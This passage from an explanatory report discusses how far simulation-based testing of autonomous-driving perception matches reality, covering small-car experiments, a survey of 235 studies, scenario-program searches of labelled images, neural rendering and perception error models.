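| Modular system, harder layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end system, second room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, second room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

For the same network, pure simulation produced five false alarms on the harder layout and missed a failure in the second room that occurred in every real run.

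The images are the likely cause in both cases. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, simulated images of the obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, so they were probably too different from the real images the network was trained on. The mixed-reality images scored 0.93. In the second room, the real background was new to the network, and the researchers suspect that the simulator's static scenery hid this change.

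For the modular system, the researchers could test the cause directly by giving the planner the true obstacle positions from the motion-capture system. All eight real runs then succeeded. This is the substitution test from the taxiing study, applied to a physical vehicle. It shows that the four real failures came from perception, and that they did not appear in simulation because the simulated sensor data was cleaner. With true positions, the gap between the simulated and real paths also shrank from 1.37 m to 0.25 m.

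The simulated car's dynamics were inaccurate. Its left-turn radius was 0.81 m smaller than the real car's 1.79 m. The published throttle results are contradictory, because they show the simulated car covering more distance than the real one in the same three seconds but at a lower average speed. Using the real car with simulated sensor data did not solve the main problem. The end-to-end system still failed all five runs on the harder layout, and in one of the modular system's two failures, it hit a different obstacle from the one it hit in reality.

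The samples are small. If the setting made no difference, a split as extreme as five failures against none would occur in less than 1% of such experiments, four of eight against none in about 8%, and three of three against none in 10%. The researchers note that the small car, the simple tracks and the limited realism of their simulator may have enlarged the gap. They expect similar problems, though of a different size, with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators.

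Mixed reality matched the number of real failures in every scenario, but the simulator still draws the added objects. If a failure depends on what those objects look like, as with the cones and the orange car, a mixed-reality test gives the network rendered versions of them on a real street.

The researchers suggest replaying critical cases from pure simulation in the hybrid settings. This would expose false alarms such as the five lane departures, but it would not have revealed the modular system's failures, because pure simulation produced no failed runs to replay.

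### What 235 studies measured

The October 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows that researchers seldom check whether a simulator leads to the right verdict. Of the 235 studies it covers, 84 dealt only with perception, 21 only with the vehicle's motion and 15 only with the behaviour of other road users. A way to reduce the gap between simulation and reality was proposed in 179 of the studies.

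To measure the gap or the success of a remedy, 107 studies compared sensor data or perception results, for example by image similarity or detection accuracy. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only 61 combined different families of measures. Of the 103 studies that proposed a remedy without also measuring the gap, 15 did not substantively evaluate the remedy.

A study can therefore show that simulated images have become more realistic without showing that the same tests fail in simulation and in reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that reducing a discrepancy between the two does not establish that their test verdicts agree. In the tests with the small car, for example, using the real car removed most of the error in vehicle dynamics but none of the five false alarms.

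### Looking for the same scene in real images

Engineers can check a simulated perception failure by running the network on matching real scenes, as suggested for the GoMentum collision. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that automates the search for matching scenes when each scene is a single image. It returns the images whose labels a Scenic program could have generated.

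Suppose the program describes a car 4 to 10 m ahead of the automated car and outside an intersection. For each image, the algorithm checks the labels in this order:

1. Is the automated car on a road?
2. Does it face the direction of traffic?
3. Is another car 4 to 10 m ahead of it?
4. Does that car's heading fit the program?
5. Is that car outside the intersection?

A solver checks whether some random choice in the program would produce the labelled value. Once a value passes, the algorithm treats it as fixed, which keeps the later checks small. The algorithm also has to try different matches between the labelled objects and those in the program, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of objects.

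Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on 700 images from nuScenes, each with at most four objects, and asked three people to search the same images. When searching for a pedestrian in an intersection, the algorithm returned 58 images, while the three people agreed on 42. Eight of the 16 additional images were correct matches that the people had missed. In the other eight, the label wrongly placed the pedestrian in the intersection, for example when the pedestrian was on the pavement nearby.

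For a car cutting in from the right, neither the algorithm nor the people found a match. An empty result shows only that the collection lacks the scene, not that the simulated failure is a false alarm. Empty results are likely to be common, because falsification often produces rare scenes. The researchers also did not run a detector on the matching images, so they don't report how many simulated failures were real.

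Missing labels can lead engineers to dismiss a genuine failure as a false alarm. The nuScenes labels in the experiment gave each object's position, heading and class but not its colour, and the algorithm ignores any parameter that the labels lack. A search for cones in front of an orange car would therefore return images with cars of any colour. If 1% of cars are orange, there is a 61% chance that 50 matching images contain no orange car. The network might then detect the cones in all 50, and engineers would wrongly conclude that it has no problem with orange cars.

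*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* extends the method to video. On 20 short videos, the algorithm was right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-4o and 45% for Claude 3.5. Those models date from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones. The algorithm's mistakes came from the labels, some of which a neural network had predicted. In one case, the labels showed a car switching from a left turn to a right turn when it was only turning left. A query with eight objects exceeded the ten-second time limit.

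### Rendering new images from recorded drives

Developers can also build the simulator from real images. In neural rendering, a program learns a three-dimensional model of a scene from a recorded drive, then draws the scene from new camera positions. Neural radiance fields (NeRFs) store the scene in a neural network, while Gaussian splatting represents it as many soft-edged blobs. *AETHER* and *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) both use reconstructed scenes for closed-loop tests.

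For falsification, a detector should make the same mistakes on rendered images as on real ones. Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, tested this with three detectors on 111 scenes from nuScenes. They rendered views from positions where they had real images and compared the detections on the two sets of images.

All three detectors did worse on the rendered images, and the average precision of one, FCOS3D, fell by more than half. Most of the loss came from missed objects and phantom detections rather than from errors in the position or size of correctly detected objects. The detections on real and rendered images also agreed less at longer distances. A search for crashes would probably exploit these additional errors and report false alarms.

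The study left out night scenes and heavy rain because no neural rendering method for driving could yet reproduce lens flare and water spray. Falsification in a simulator with this limitation would miss failures caused by flare or spray. The study also tested camera positions between recorded ones, which are easier to render than positions off the recorded route. A falsifier often moves the car off that route, where engineers have no real image for comparison. *AETHER* addresses this with a "trust region", calibrated on perception, for views beyond the recorded drive.

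Lindström and colleagues narrowed the gap between the detectors' performance on real and rendered images by training them on some rendered images. FCOS3D's precision on rendered images rose by 74%, while its precision on real ones fell slightly. The test results then apply to the retrained detector, so a manufacturer would have to install that version in its cars for the results to be relevant. Rendering has improved since 2024, but the practitioners interviewed in 2026 said Gaussian splatting still had difficulty with materials, reflections and deformation.

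Even when a network gives the same output for a real image and its synthetic counterpart, it may have used different evidence. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) compares this evidence in matched pairs of real and synthetic images. For each image, a program searches for a small change to the pixels that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The pixels that change most indicate what the output depends on.

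One study used synthetic images from ten generators to test a steering network and two networks that mark lanes and drivable areas. Whether a network used similar evidence in real and synthetic images was at most weakly related to how similar the images looked or how similar its outputs were. Suppose a network steers by the lane markings in real images and by the skyline in synthetic ones. Its outputs may agree while both features are present, but a search that varies the skyline will produce false alarms, and one that varies the markings may miss real failures.

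Safaei and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic and limit their conclusions to the one pair of datasets they used. Training the image generators to preserve the evidence gave no advantage in their tests.

### Doing without the images

Innes and Ramamoorthy, who argue that photorealism may be unnecessary, state exactly what their perception error model has to achieve:

for every scene s: f(s) = m(g(s))

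Here f(s) is the real detector's result, m is the error model, and g(s) is a short description of the scene, such as an obstacle's type, distance and occlusion. If the condition holds, poor graphics can't cause false alarms, because the simulation uses no images.

But the condition can't hold if two scenes have the same description and the detector makes a mistake in only one of them, as with the cones and the orange car when the description leaves out colour. Innes and Ramamoorthy expect a company to cover such cases by employing people to record more features of each image.

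However, more features require more data. Ten additional yes-or-no features would divide the 37,498 obstacles into 1,024 groups averaging 37 obstacles each. If the detector found all 37 in one group, its true miss probability there could still be as high as 7.8%, at 95% confidence. If the error model assumed a miss probability of 1% instead, it could underestimate the probability of seven misses in a row by a factor of about 1.8 million, even if misses are independent.

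An error model can fill such gaps with data from similar groups, but this works only if the detector behaves similarly across those groups. Checking that requires real images of the unusual scenes, which a dataset is most likely to lack.
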